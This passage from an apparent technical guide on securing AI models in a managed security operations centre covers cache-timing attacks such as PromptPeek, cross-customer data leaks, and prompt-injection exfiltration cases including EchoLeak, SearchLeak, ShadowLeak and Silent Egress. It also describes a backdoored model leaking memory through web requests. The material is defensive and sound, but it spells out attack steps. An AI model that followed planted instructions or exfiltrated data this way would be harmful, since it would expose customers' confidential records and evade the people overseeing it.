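Strict separation has a serious drawback, because customers pay a managed SOC partly for what it learns from other customers. Suppose an attacker broke into a law firm's mailbox in March and is now attacking a clinic from the same IP address. If the model can search only the clinic's tickets, it may treat the address as new, and the SOC will miss a warning that was already in its records. Small customers lose the most, since their own histories contain few real attacks.

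The SOC can give the clinic the warning it needs without sharing the law firm's ticket. It can keep a shared list of outside addresses, domains, malware fingerprints and attack methods, with the month it first saw each one and how serious the attack was. It can also share detection rules and queries that contain no customer-specific names, thresholds or exceptions. Internal server names, staff accounts, backup schedules and the text of tickets should stay in each customer's own store.

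The list should include warnings but not notes that an activity is harmless. An address that attacked the law firm deserves attention at the clinic, but a transfer that is harmless at the clinic may be theft at the law firm. This rule would have kept the backup note in the clinic's store. As with unconfirmed threat reports, a person should approve any block based on an entry, because a false entry could now affect 40 customers at once.

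Even a short entry can identify a victim. A phishing domain may contain the law firm's name, and "a legal customer, in March" is nearly as revealing if the SOC has only one legal customer. Entries can also reveal more together than they do separately. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) uses 288 invented cases to test whether agents combine records from several sessions into a sensitive fact that no single record contains. Its results suggest that what memories reveal together depends more on how they connect than on the details in each one. The SOC should therefore leave out the customer's sector and the exact time, and avoid reference numbers that link entries from the same incident.

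Customers may also disagree about what is private. The tests in *Who Remembers What?* (2026) use survey answers to decide which facts each invented user wants to keep private, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and shareable for another. Each customer's contract with the managed SOC can specify which kinds of information the SOC may add to the shared list, and the SOC's software can reject everything else. An analyst should approve each new entry at first, because a model that writes entries from tickets could make the same mistakes as the agents in *PiSAs*.

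When the clinic's analyst asks about the address again, the software searches for it in the clinic's own tickets and the shared list. The model can answer that the clinic has three related tickets and that the address has been on the SOC's list since March for a successful account break-in. This is enough to make the alert urgent. If the analyst needs to know what the intruder did after logging in, they can open the law firm's ticket themselves, in a separate session that saves nothing to the clinic's memory.

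## Closing leaks in shared model servers

Separate memory stores keep the law firm's tickets out of the clinic's context window, but the same model server may still process both customers' requests. If the SOC uses a hosted model, the server also handles requests from unrelated organisations. Another user of the server may be able to infer part of a prompt from how quickly the server handles their own requests. A bug may also send one customer's text to another.

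### How one server answers many customers

A graphics card can work on many requests at once, so the server groups waiting requests into a batch and writes one token of each answer at a time. When it finishes one answer, another request joins the batch.

To choose each new token, the model uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token in the context window, called a key and a value. The server stores them in the card's memory, in a key-value cache (KV cache), so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for every new token. In each layer of the model, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it:

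$$(k_t, v_t) = g(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the cache entries for those tokens are identical. Servers save memory by finding such matches and sharing the entries between requests (*The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, 2024). Reuse stops at the first token that differs. Sharing suits SOC prompts well because they usually start with the same long instructions and end with a different alert.

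Reuse does not change the answer, but other users may be able to detect it. Suppose an outsider shares a server with the clinic and sends a prompt they think the clinic has sent. If the entries are already in the cache, the server skips computing them and the first token arrives sooner. Some servers also move such requests forward in the queue, and many APIs report the number of cached tokens with each reply. Any of these signals reveals that someone recently sent the same opening text.

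The outsider can then add one guessed token and try again. If a secret has *m* tokens with *c* possible values each, this takes at most *c* × *m* guesses, compared with up to *c*ᵐ for guessing the whole secret at once. For eight tokens with four possible values each, the maximum is 32 guesses instead of 65,536.

### PromptPeek

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order in which a server replies to requests. The researchers tested it on their own server, which ran Llama2-13B on one graphics card with SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. SGLang's scheduler first serves the waiting request with the longest cached opening.

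The attacker starts with the part of the victim's prompt they already know and uses a model on their own computer to generate likely next tokens. They fill the server's queue with identical dummy requests that end in an unlikely token, add one request for each guess, then send more dummies. The text of the first dummies is cached, so later dummies match it in full. A correct guess matches the victim's cached text to the same length and keeps its place between the two groups of dummies. Wrong guesses match one token fewer, so the scheduler moves them to the back.

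The attacker needs only an ordinary account and knowledge of how the model splits text into tokens, which providers usually publish. But the attack works only if the attacker's requests reach the same card as the victim's, the server shares cache entries between users, and the victim's entries stay in memory long enough.

Wu and colleagues report a 95% success rate when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted only the details the victim had filled in. Both rates count partial recovery as success. On average, the attack recovered 81% of the text in the first case and 99% in the second.

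The prompts most like a SOC's were 180 templates with blanks, taken from an online marketplace. When the attacker knew the template, PromptPeek recovered all the filled-in details in 170 of them, using an average of 3,115 guesses each, not counting dummy requests. Without the template, it recovered only 56 of the 180 prompts in full.

These results come from a server with one victim and no other users. In a separate test, PromptPeek recovered less text once more than 200 simulated users shared the card, because their requests pushed the victim's entries out of memory. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud service, where the attacker's guesses and the victim's prompt might go to different machines.

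### Cache sharing at commercial providers

According to Zhou and colleagues, Gu and colleagues audited 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024 and detected prompt caching at eight of them. Seven of the eight shared the cache between users.

The largest providers now document narrower cache boundaries. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, but only by organisation when the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Sun and colleagues also tested three unnamed providers. Two kept the caches apart, but at the third, two teams that used the same conversation identifier seemed to share a cache. The test did not establish why.

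These boundaries protect a SOC from strangers, but they do not separate the managed SOC's 40 customers from one another if it sends all their requests through one account. Sun and colleagues tested the same arrangement in gateways and resellers with four requests. One customer sends a long random text, a second customer sends the same text, the first repeats it, and the second sends a different text. With OpenAI's models, the reported cached-token counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. The second count would have been 0 if the customers had separate caches, so the second customer had read cache entries that the first had created.

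All five open-source gateways the researchers ran, including LiteLLM, showed this pattern with both OpenAI and Anthropic when two customers shared a provider key. None of the five gives each customer a separate provider key by default. On OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, the researchers found reads between accounts on 12 of 28 popular models. They found none for one model on the route they tested, got inconclusive results for 11, and did not test the other four. On one OpenRouter route, the reads stopped in all five trials when each account supplied its own provider key.

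They also recovered eight consecutive unknown words through a production service, choosing each from four known options. This took 258 requests, including the checks that ruled out false matches. With 2,048 options for each word, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. The attack requires the provider to report cached tokens one at a time. Some services report them in blocks of 128, which makes guessing much harder but can still reveal a correct guess at the edge of a block.

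### What an outsider could learn about a SOC

The instructions at the start of a SOC prompt are the easiest part to obtain. They may be the same for every customer of a product, and Zhou and colleagues cite research in which simple questions reliably extracted such instructions from commercial applications.

The log lines vary much more, but some of their values are easy to guess one token at a time. A time in hours, minutes and seconds has 86,400 possible values, but if each of the three parts is a separate token, an attacker needs at most 24 + 60 + 60 = 144 guesses. Random passwords and unusual server names are much harder to guess. In Wu and colleagues' tests, more than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but one part of the word "Frankish" took 4,093 when the attacker had no background knowledge.

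The clinic's attacker already knows part of the log, because they chose the usernames and made the login attempts. If they could reproduce the SOC's prompt exactly, they could learn from a cache match that the model had examined their activity, and change their methods before an analyst responded. Placing a value the attacker doesn't know, such as a random case number, before those log lines would prevent the match unless they could guess it.

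An attacker also needs a way to send text that begins exactly like a triage prompt. The managed SOC's customers cannot do this if they can use only a chat assistant with different opening instructions. A customer with direct access to the gateway could send any text, so the SOC should not give customers keys to the provider account it uses for triage.

Cache timing is therefore a modest risk for a SOC whose own software sends every request, and a more serious one if customers can call the model directly. In both recovery experiments, the researchers controlled the victim's prompts. Neither study shows that criminals have used the method.

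Someone who can watch the SOC's network traffic doesn't need an account. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack by Weiss and colleagues on assistants that send each token in a separate encrypted packet as they write it. The packet sizes reveal the length of each token. A specially trained model used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of responses and infer the topic of 55%. The SOC doesn't need to display answers word by word for automated triage, so it can request complete answers instead.

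### Bugs that deliver data to the wrong customer

A delivery bug can expose readable text to someone who was not looking for it. The best-known example is the ChatGPT incident of March 20, 2023, which OpenAI explained four days later. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, an in-memory database, and reused a pool of connections to it. Each connection returned replies in the order it had received requests.

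The fault occurred when a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply. The reply stayed on the connection, and the next request on it received that reply, even if that request came from another user. Usually the data was of the wrong type and caused an error. If the type matched, the server treated the data as valid and showed it to the wrong person. That morning OpenAI had made a change that caused many more cancellations.

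A bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of a card number, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The company fixed the bug and added checks that the data matched the user who requested it. The fault was not in the language model, so better training could not have prevented it.

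A comparable leak in 2026 came from the KV cache. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes it to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) reports that 155 responses between August 27 and September 9 contained text from other customers' requests.

Cloudflare used one group of graphics cards to process prompts and another to write answers. It had set the model to accept 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the first group had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the difference and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error, but SGLang accepted them. As is common, the servers did not clear cache memory between requests, because clearing it takes time, so the model could read what earlier requests had left there.

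All 155 responses were to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. At 200 tokens per log line, that is about 3,400 lines, far more than a normal triage request. But the leaked text belonged to other customers, so sending only short prompts would not necessarily have protected a customer. A security researcher found the leak and reported it to Cloudflare, whose own tests had not caught it. Cornelißen advises anyone who runs SGLang with the same division of work to update it.

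Reports about Anthropic in June 2026 are much less certain. In *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”*, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported that several developers had received other users' output from Claude's API during an outage. The outlet relied on social media posts and a security blog, and treated the leak as unconfirmed.

A SOC can catch some misdelivered answers itself. Its software can put a random code at the end of each request, tell the model to repeat the code, and reject any answer without the right code before saving it. This would detect a complete answer meant for someone else, but not a correct answer that includes a few lines of another customer's text. It also can't show the SOC that its own data has gone to someone else.

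Gateways can have a similar fault if they save complete answers and reuse them for repeated questions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* lists cache-key mix-ups as one cause of leaks between contexts. A cache key is the label used to find a saved entry, and if it leaves out the customer's identity, the law firm could receive an answer written for the clinic. Triage gains little from saved answers, so the SOC should turn this feature off.

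### The cost of separate caches

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the timing attacks to cache keys that servers calculate from the text alone. The remedy is to include a secret value for each customer in the calculation, so that the same text from the clinic and the law firm has different keys and neither customer can find the other's entries. The server still reuses entries within each customer's requests, but it has to process the shared instructions separately for each customer.

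If *T* customers share an opening of *L* tokens, the extra work each time the caches fill is

$$(T-1) \times L$$

For the managed SOC, with 40 customers and a 2,000-token opening, this comes to 78,000 tokens. If the SOC sends its 20,000 daily log lines in 400 batches of 50, ten batches per customer, and each line takes 160 tokens, the server has to process 3.2 million tokens of log text a day however the cache is arranged.

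| Arrangement | Instruction tokens processed per day | Total with log text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cache for all customers | 2,000 | 3,202,000 | – |
| One cache per customer | 80,000 | 3,280,000 | 2.4% |
| No reuse | 800,000 | 4,000,000 | 25% |

The first two rows assume that cache entries last all day. If the server deletes unused entries after five minutes, a shared cache still works, because one of the 400 batches arrives every 3.6 minutes on average. Each customer's batches arrive 2.4 hours apart, so a separate cache would be empty every time and the increase would be the full 25%. At the $10 per million input tokens used in the earlier cost example, separating the 40 customers would add at most $8 a day, which is a small cost.

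Other workloads can cost much more to separate. In Sun and colleagues' simulation of agents with long standard instructions and short user messages, complete separation cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as sharing. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them added 1.7–2.5%. An outsider can then learn that someone uses the instructions, but can't test guesses about the logs. The shared part must not contain anything about a particular customer, such as the clinic's list of exceptions.

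A SOC that runs its own server also needs memory for each cached copy of a prompt's opening. Wu and colleagues put the KV cache at roughly 1 MB per token, so 40 copies of a 2,000-token opening would take about 80 GB, the entire memory of the card they used. Newer models often need less, and the server can delete unused copies.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Timing leaks between customers | Delivery bugs | Main cost |
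|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or secret value per customer | Stops cache matches | Does not stop misdelivered replies or reads of old memory | Shared text processed for each customer |
| Shared instructions, separate logs | Reveals only use of the instructions | Same gaps | Careful separation of public and private text |
| Sharing only text that a detector considers harmless | Reduced | Same gaps | Missed secrets |
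| No reuse between requests | Stops cache matches | Same gaps | All text processed every time |
| Clearing memory before another request uses it | Does not stop matches with live entries | Prevents reads of old memory | Time spent clearing |
| Dedicated server per customer | Removes the shared cache | Limits most server faults to one customer | Idle hardware |

Using detectors to find sensitive text gives weaker protection than keeping caches separate. *CachePrune* (2026) proposes sharing only the cache entries for text that a detector considers non-sensitive. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar system, SafeKV, which stopped more than 94% of timing attacks on average and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with separate caches. SOC logs are hard for such detectors because an ordinary-looking server name may be confidential.

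Dedicated servers protect best against mistakes in shared software, but they are expensive. Canale's reserved graphics card cost about $190 for two days, so 40 of them would cost about $1.4 million a year. One dedicated server for the whole SOC would cost a fortieth as much and keep outsiders off it, but the SOC's customers would still share it.

Some providers also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data in use from the machine's operator. Zhou and colleagues report that it slows most requests by less than 7% on one generation of NVIDIA cards. Confidential computing can't be relied on to contain a flaw in the model server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who used a vulnerability in SGLang to run their own code on one of the company's servers. On November 8 the intruder could have observed requests, including those in confidential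 mode, as the server processed them.

The managed SOC's best choice depends on where it runs the model. If it uses Anthropic's own API, it can create a workspace for each customer, up to 100 per organisation. If it runs its own model on vLLM, it can put a secret value for each customer in the request field "cache_salt". OpenAI does not let the SOC buy extra organisations for itself, but the SOC can add a key to each request that influences which cache the request uses. When Sun and colleagues gave each customer a different key, reads between customers fell from three in three trials to none. OpenAI does not promise that this key is a security boundary, and one of LiteLLM's interfaces dropped it before the request reached the provider.

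If none of these is available, the SOC can insert a secret code for each customer between the instructions and the logs. In Sun and colleagues' tests, these codes typically took 17 to 24 tokens. With two versions of the code, a local model's score on simple tasks fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85, but 48 requests to a commercial model showed no harm. The SOC should check that the code does not affect its verdicts.

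### Questions for a provider

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Who can share cache entries with us? | Only our organisation, or a smaller unit that we can create for each customer |
| Do you guarantee that boundary? | Yes, in writing, including for retries and backup routes |
| How long do entries last, and where do you store them? | A stated limit for both memory and disk |
| Can other customers see the effects of our cached text? | No, whether through timing, queue order or token counts |
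| How do you stop a request from reading old memory? | The server clears the memory, or refuses to read anything that the current request did not write |
| How do you match replies to customers? | An identity check on every reply, tested with cancelled requests |
| What happens to a prompt that is too long? | An error, with tests that inspect the answer as well as the status code |
| When will you tell us about a leak? | Within a fixed number of days, with the affected requests identified |

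The SOC can check the first answer by running the four-request test with invented text and two of its own customer set-ups. It should send the requests through its real gateway, because the gateway may replace the key or drop the field that keeps customers apart. If the response to the second request shows cached tokens, the two set-ups share a cache. A count of zero is evidence of separation only if the response to the third request, from the set-up that sent the text first, does show cached tokens. The SOC should repeat the test after any change to the gateway, the provider account or the model.

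## Limiting what a misled model can do

Separate stores and caches keep the clinic's data away from other customers, but text that an attacker planted in the clinic's own logs can still mislead the model. Input defences reduce that risk without removing it. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) accepts that some injections will succeed and tries to design its products so that these injections do no harm. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that catches most attacks, from deterministic ones, such as access controls, which prevent a particular outcome whatever the model does.

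The harm a misled model can do depends on what it can read, what it can change and where its output can go. To investigate the clinic's alert, an agent needs to search the clinic's logs and past cases. The SOC can give it a read-only account that covers only the clinic and expires when the investigation ends. Microsoft's guidance on agents recommends granting such permissions only when the agent needs them and removing them after each use.

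Some permissions are much more dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential records and also contact any internet address can leak data without changing anything. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) recommends separating tools that read memory from tools that send data over the network, so that one run can't use both without explicit authorisation. A SOC can split the work between two agents, but the second should receive only fixed fields, because free text from the first could carry the attacker's instructions.

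### A closed list of actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, by Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, describes a SOC response system in which the model chooses from six actions and never writes a command. The actions are to block an internet address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the SOC's software supplies. The model also names the target, such as the address to block.

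Ordinary software then confirms that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, and inserts the target into a command template for the machine's operating system. Before sending the command, it checks that the command uses only approved programs and contains no characters that could start a second command. If planted text causes the model to give an address followed by extra instructions, the format check rejects it. The software also limits how many actions it sends at once and how soon it can repeat an action against the same target.

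A SOC that builds its own agent can't assume that the agent framework checks the values passed to tools. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked those values by default.

Koutidis and colleagues tested the system on 54 simulated alerts from three kinds of attack, with every action requiring a person's approval. The model proposed 41 actions. For password guessing, it proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. For an attacker's remote command session, it proposed stopping a process but took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected the action. For the misuse of a valid account, it proposed four address blocks but never proposed disabling the account.

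Those four blocks would have passed every check. They were harmless, but they would have left the stolen account working, so the attacker could have logged in again from another address.

### Valid actions against the wrong target

The format check can confirm that a target is an internet address but not that it is the right one. Suppose the clinic's attacker connects through a mobile network that puts hundreds of customers behind one address, including two of the clinic's doctors. Blocking that address would also lock out the doctors. The attacker could do more damage through the username field. If they try the usernames of 48 staff and the model proposes disabling every account under attack, the software receives 48 correctly formatted requests and disables all 48 accounts.

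The SOC therefore needs checks on the target itself. The software should identify the customer from the ticket and confirm that the target belongs to that customer or appears in a system-generated field of the alert. It should check the target against a protected list of servers, accounts and partner addresses that no automatic action may touch. It should cap the number of targets per incident, perhaps at three, and send anything above the cap to an analyst. Shared addresses can still cause mistakes, so blocks should expire.

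### A filtering proxy and its daily cost

Koutidis and colleagues also used NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, to filter what passes between the SOC's software and the model. The first model call checks whether a request contains an attacker's instructions or merely describes an attack. If the request passes, a second call does the analysis, and a third checks the answer for personal details and information about internal systems.

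A test of input filtering used 200 hostile texts and 1,000 ordinary log lines, with a 14-billion-parameter model running on one Apple computer. When asked directly to classify the texts, the model detected 50 of the 200 hostile ones. With the filtering proxy, it detected 189 and wrongly blocked one ordinary line.

They then tried two first stages that need less computation. One searches for known disguises without using a model. The other, a cascade, uses a 3-billion-parameter model to assess each request and sends only suspicious ones to the full proxy. The last column below multiplies the median time by the managed SOC's 20,000 daily log lines. It assumes that each line is a separate request and that one machine handles them in turn. Actual totals would differ because some requests take much longer than the median.

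| Arrangement | Hostile texts detected | Ordinary lines blocked | Model calls per request | Median time | Time for 20,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1 | 0.31 s | 1.7 hours |
| Full proxy | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3 | 14.14 s | 78.6 hours |
| Disguise check, then full proxy | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s | 78.4 hours |
| Small model, then full proxy | 58.0% | 0.0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s | 1.0 hour |

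At 78.6 hours of work a day, the full proxy would need at least four such machines running constantly. Faster hardware would help, but each accepted request would still need three calls. Sending the lines in 400 batches of 50 would cut the total to 1.6 hours if each request took the same time. However, longer prompts take longer, and one suspicious line would block the other 49 in its batch.

The cascade is fast because the small model passes most requests, but many hostile ones therefore reach the main model without any warning. When the full proxy rechecked everything the small model had passed, detection returned to 95.0%, but the average rose to 3.64 calls per request, more than the proxy needs by itself.

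A false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 20 wrongly blocked requests a day. Because this estimate is based on a single error in 1,000 lines, the true number could plausibly be from almost none to about 110. The SOC must send every blocked request to an analyst, because if its software treated a blocked request as "nothing found", an attacker could hide an alert by triggering the filter.

The 94.5% figure is weak evidence about attacks on triage. Of the 200 hostile texts, 150 were general jailbreak prompts placed inside web requests and log entries. Such prompts try to make a model help with something harmful. The other 50 had SOC-specific changes, but these only disguised the same kind of prompt with lookalike letters, encoding, fake system labels or invisible characters. The test had no category for plausible false explanations of errors, the type of planted text that fooled operations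 agents most often. The disguise check caught all 50 altered texts, but the researchers had written it to reverse those four changes.

The managed SOC should run the disguise check on everything, since it needs no model call. It can reserve the full proxy for alerts where the model may propose an action. The 14-second delay matters less for those alerts, although Koutidis and colleagues consider the proxy too slow for decisions such as whether to allow a login. The third call may also block useful reports, because incident reports usually contain staff names and internal addresses. The pseudonyms that a SOC substitutes before sending data to a provider would reduce this problem.

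### Checking a response plan against policy

An action can have a valid format and a correct target but still break the SOC's rules. Restoring a server from backup, for example, may destroy evidence of how the intruder got in. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested software that checks a model's whole response plan before an analyst reviews it.

The experiment used 200 closed incidents from a real SOC in the financial sector, with identifying details removed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each planned a response to every incident twice, once with the SOC's policy in the prompt and once without it, producing 800 plans. The models could choose from five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outgoing connection, and restore a machine.

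The policy's four rules required a plan to isolate a machine that showed a particular sign of remote control, collect evidence before restoring a machine, get approval for isolation, and get approval for restoration. The checking software can add a missing step, insert a prerequisite in the right place, or remove an action that lacks approval. It doesn't use a model, so it always makes the same corrections to the same plan.

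| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the policy in the prompt | With the policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |

Giving Claude the policy made it much more likely to break that policy, and Barbieri and colleagues do not establish why. The models never chose an action outside the list, so a closed list alone would not have stopped any of these violations. The software removed 466 unapproved actions: 431 restorations and 35 isolations.

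No plan lost a step that the analysts had taken, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The analysts' records contained no restorations, and the number of isolations that the software removed, 35, equals the number that only the models had proposed, so removing these actions could not reduce the overlap with the analysts' work. The study also had no approval logs, so it inferred the analysts' approvals from the type of task recorded. This helps explain why none of the analysts' own plans broke a rule.

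The real incidents never triggered the rules on mandatory isolation and collecting evidence first, so the main result covers only approvals. The software also can't detect a missing step unless a rule requires it. Analysts had reset administrator passwords in 191 incidents. The models wrote four plans for each of these, and 515 of the 764 plans left out the reset. A SOC should write a rule for each step it never wants to omit, and keep the policy check outside the prompt.

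### How an answer can carry data out

A model that can't change anything can still leak data through its answers. A well-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an organisation's emails and files to answer employees' questions. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security extracted data with one email, without the user clicking anything.

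The email was long and covered many topics that employees might ask about, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. The attacker worded its instructions as a request to the employee, so Microsoft's injection classifier missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot loaded the email into its context window alongside internal documents. It then wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included the most sensitive information in that window.

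Two more safeguards should have stopped the leak. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed a less common link format. The employee's browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received. The browser requested the image automatically, and the Teams service passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer did not show the source of the instructions.

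*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the discovery to January 2025 and Microsoft's fix to May. Microsoft published the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

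A similar flaw appeared in the same product a year later. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot made its answer safe only after it had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. This time the approved domain belonged to Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

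Neither case involved a SOC, but SOC models also read attackers' emails, because employees report phishing messages to the SOC. If the console displays the model's answer as a web page, a planted image address could send case details out through the analyst's browser. An incident report emailed to the clinic could do the same when someone there opens it.

The SOC can prevent this by showing the model's answers as plain text, without images or clickable links. If analysts need links, software can create them from case numbers. A console that displays formatted text should clean each part before the browser receives it. Varonis also recommends checking the list of approved domains for services that fetch web addresses supplied by users. Reddy and Gujral advise keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the prompt. A SOC can go further by using a model with no access to case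 data to read the reported email and return a few fixed fields.

### Closing outbound connections

An agent with a web tool can send data out without putting anything suspicious in its answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions. In about 89% of 480 runs, the agent sent confidential text from its context window to the researchers' server. Checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the data across several requests reduced the amount in any one request by 73% and evaded simple leak detectors.

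The 89% does not predict the rate for a SOC using a stronger model, because the agent ran on a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and the researchers put the secret directly in its context window. The more useful result is that restricting the domains the agent could contact and checking redirects worked considerably better than adding warnings to the prompt.

Guardrail products can miss such leaks because the outgoing request looks relevant to the task. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested a model with a backdoor that encoded private memory in ordinary-looking web requests. The three defences tested, including NeMo Guardrails, checked retrieved text for malicious content and did not stop the leak.

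The SOC should block the agent's outbound connections by default and allow only the services it needs, such as the SIEM, the case store and the model provider. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) notes that an agent's requests come from inside the organisation's network, so they may reach pages that outsiders can't. The block should cover administration pages and the internal services that give cloud machines their credentials.

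Reputation lookups are harder to restrict, because the agent has to ask about outside domains. If it may look up any name, one part of that name can have 63 characters, each with 37 common possibilities. That can carry

$$63 \times \log_2 37 \approx 328 \text{ bits}$$

or about 41 bytes, enough for most passwords. An attacker who owns the rest of the domain could read the data when the lookup reaches their server. If software lets the agent choose only from five domains that already appear in the alert, each lookup carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A limit of ten lookups per case would then allow only 23 bits through this choice, though the timing of lookups could reveal a little more.

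These controls must apply wherever the agent runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email caused ChatGPT's research agent to send inbox data to an attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network monitoring could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. A SOC that uses a hosted agent has to set the outbound rules in the provider's product or leave the web tool off.

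### When people approve too easily

Many designs leave the riskiest decisions to an analyst. But the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance on the models the highest of the five risks they assessed, above invented answers and data leakage. One manager said that after the model has worked well for a while, an analyst skips one review because it is easier, and then skips more. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

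Participants in the study blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. These are their own accounts, and the study did not measure how often reviewers approve a wrong action. Many participants also wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people, which would catch more attacks but also create more of the work that tires reviewers.

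If Barbieri and colleagues' software had sent the 466 unapproved actions to an analyst instead of removing them, it would have created 58 approval requests per 100 plans. At three minutes each, those 58 requests would take almost three hours. The policy check should therefore remove actions that the SOC would never approve, and analysts should see only those that need judgement.

The approver also needs more than the model's summary, which may repeat an attacker's false explanation. For a proposal to disconnect the clinic's remote-access server, the screen should show:

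- the exact action, the server's name and owner, and the customer
- the successful login and other evidence from fields that the visitor can't write, with links to the original records
- who will lose access, for how long, and how to reverse the action
- any relevant text that came from outside, labelled as untrusted

The model's explanation should come last, so that the analyst considers the evidence first. Nobody has tested this order in a SOC, but one practitioner warned Thurner and colleagues that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

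Each approval should cover one action on one target and expire after a few minutes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent that retries or restarts a task can carry out the same approved action several times. The SOC's software therefore has to count each use of an approval and store the count outside the prompt, where neither the model nor a restart can change it.

Some actions justify a second approver. Participants in Thurner and colleagues' study described this practice for new playbooks. If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong actions independently, both will miss 4%. If both read the same misleading summary, the figure could stay close to 20%. The second reviewer should therefore open the original records before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

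### When waiting is more dangerous

Requiring approval for every action gives a fast attacker more time. Security chiefs interviewed by Thurner and colleagues considered automation essential because of the number of alerts. One analyst in the study said a late response is worse than a wrongly locked account: "it's not a big deal, the admin can unlock it the next day." Another thought automated responses were too risky. Both analysts can be right, because locking out a clinic's receptionist overnight does much less harm than locking out the doctor on call.

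Suppose *p* is the probability that an alert is a real attack, *D* is the damage an attacker would do while the SOC waits for approval, and *H* is the harm from acting on a false alarm. If the action would prevent that damage, acting immediately costs less on average when

$$pD > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{H}{D+H}$$

Suppose ransomware would destroy 300 hours of the clinic's work during a 20-minute wait. If wrongly disconnecting one receptionist's laptop would lose one hour of work, the SOC should disconnect it when the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.33%. If wrongly disconnecting the patient-records server would lose 200 hours, the probability has to exceed 40%. The formula doesn't account for attackers who cause false alarms on purpose, so the SOC also needs the cap on targets.

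An action may be automatic if it meets four conditions: the SOC can reverse it within minutes, it affects one unprotected target, it expires, and an ordinary detection rule has found supporting evidence in the customer's own telemetry. The last condition stops the model from starting an action by itself. For the managed SOC, these conditions could apply as follows.

| Action | Who approves it |
|---|---|
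| Raise an alert's priority | Nobody |
| Disconnect one staff laptop for 30 minutes | Nobody, if the four conditions hold |
| Block one outside address for an hour | Nobody, if the four conditions hold |
| Lock one ordinary account for 30 minutes | Nobody, if the four conditions hold; one analyst for doctors and administrators |
| Disconnect a server or reset an administrator's password | One analyst |
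| Delete files, restore a server, or act on more than three targets | Two people |
| Change the action list, protected list or approval rules | Two people, and the model may not propose it |

The time limits are judgements that each customer should adjust. An attacker can wait for a compromised laptop to reconnect after 30 minutes and then resume the attack. The software should therefore call an analyst as soon as it disconnects the laptop, and call a second if nobody has responded after 15 minutes. Only a person should be able to extend the disconnection. The clinic can choose in advance to keep a laptop disconnected until someone answers, if it has a spare for the receptionist.

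## Testing the system and deciding whether to accept it

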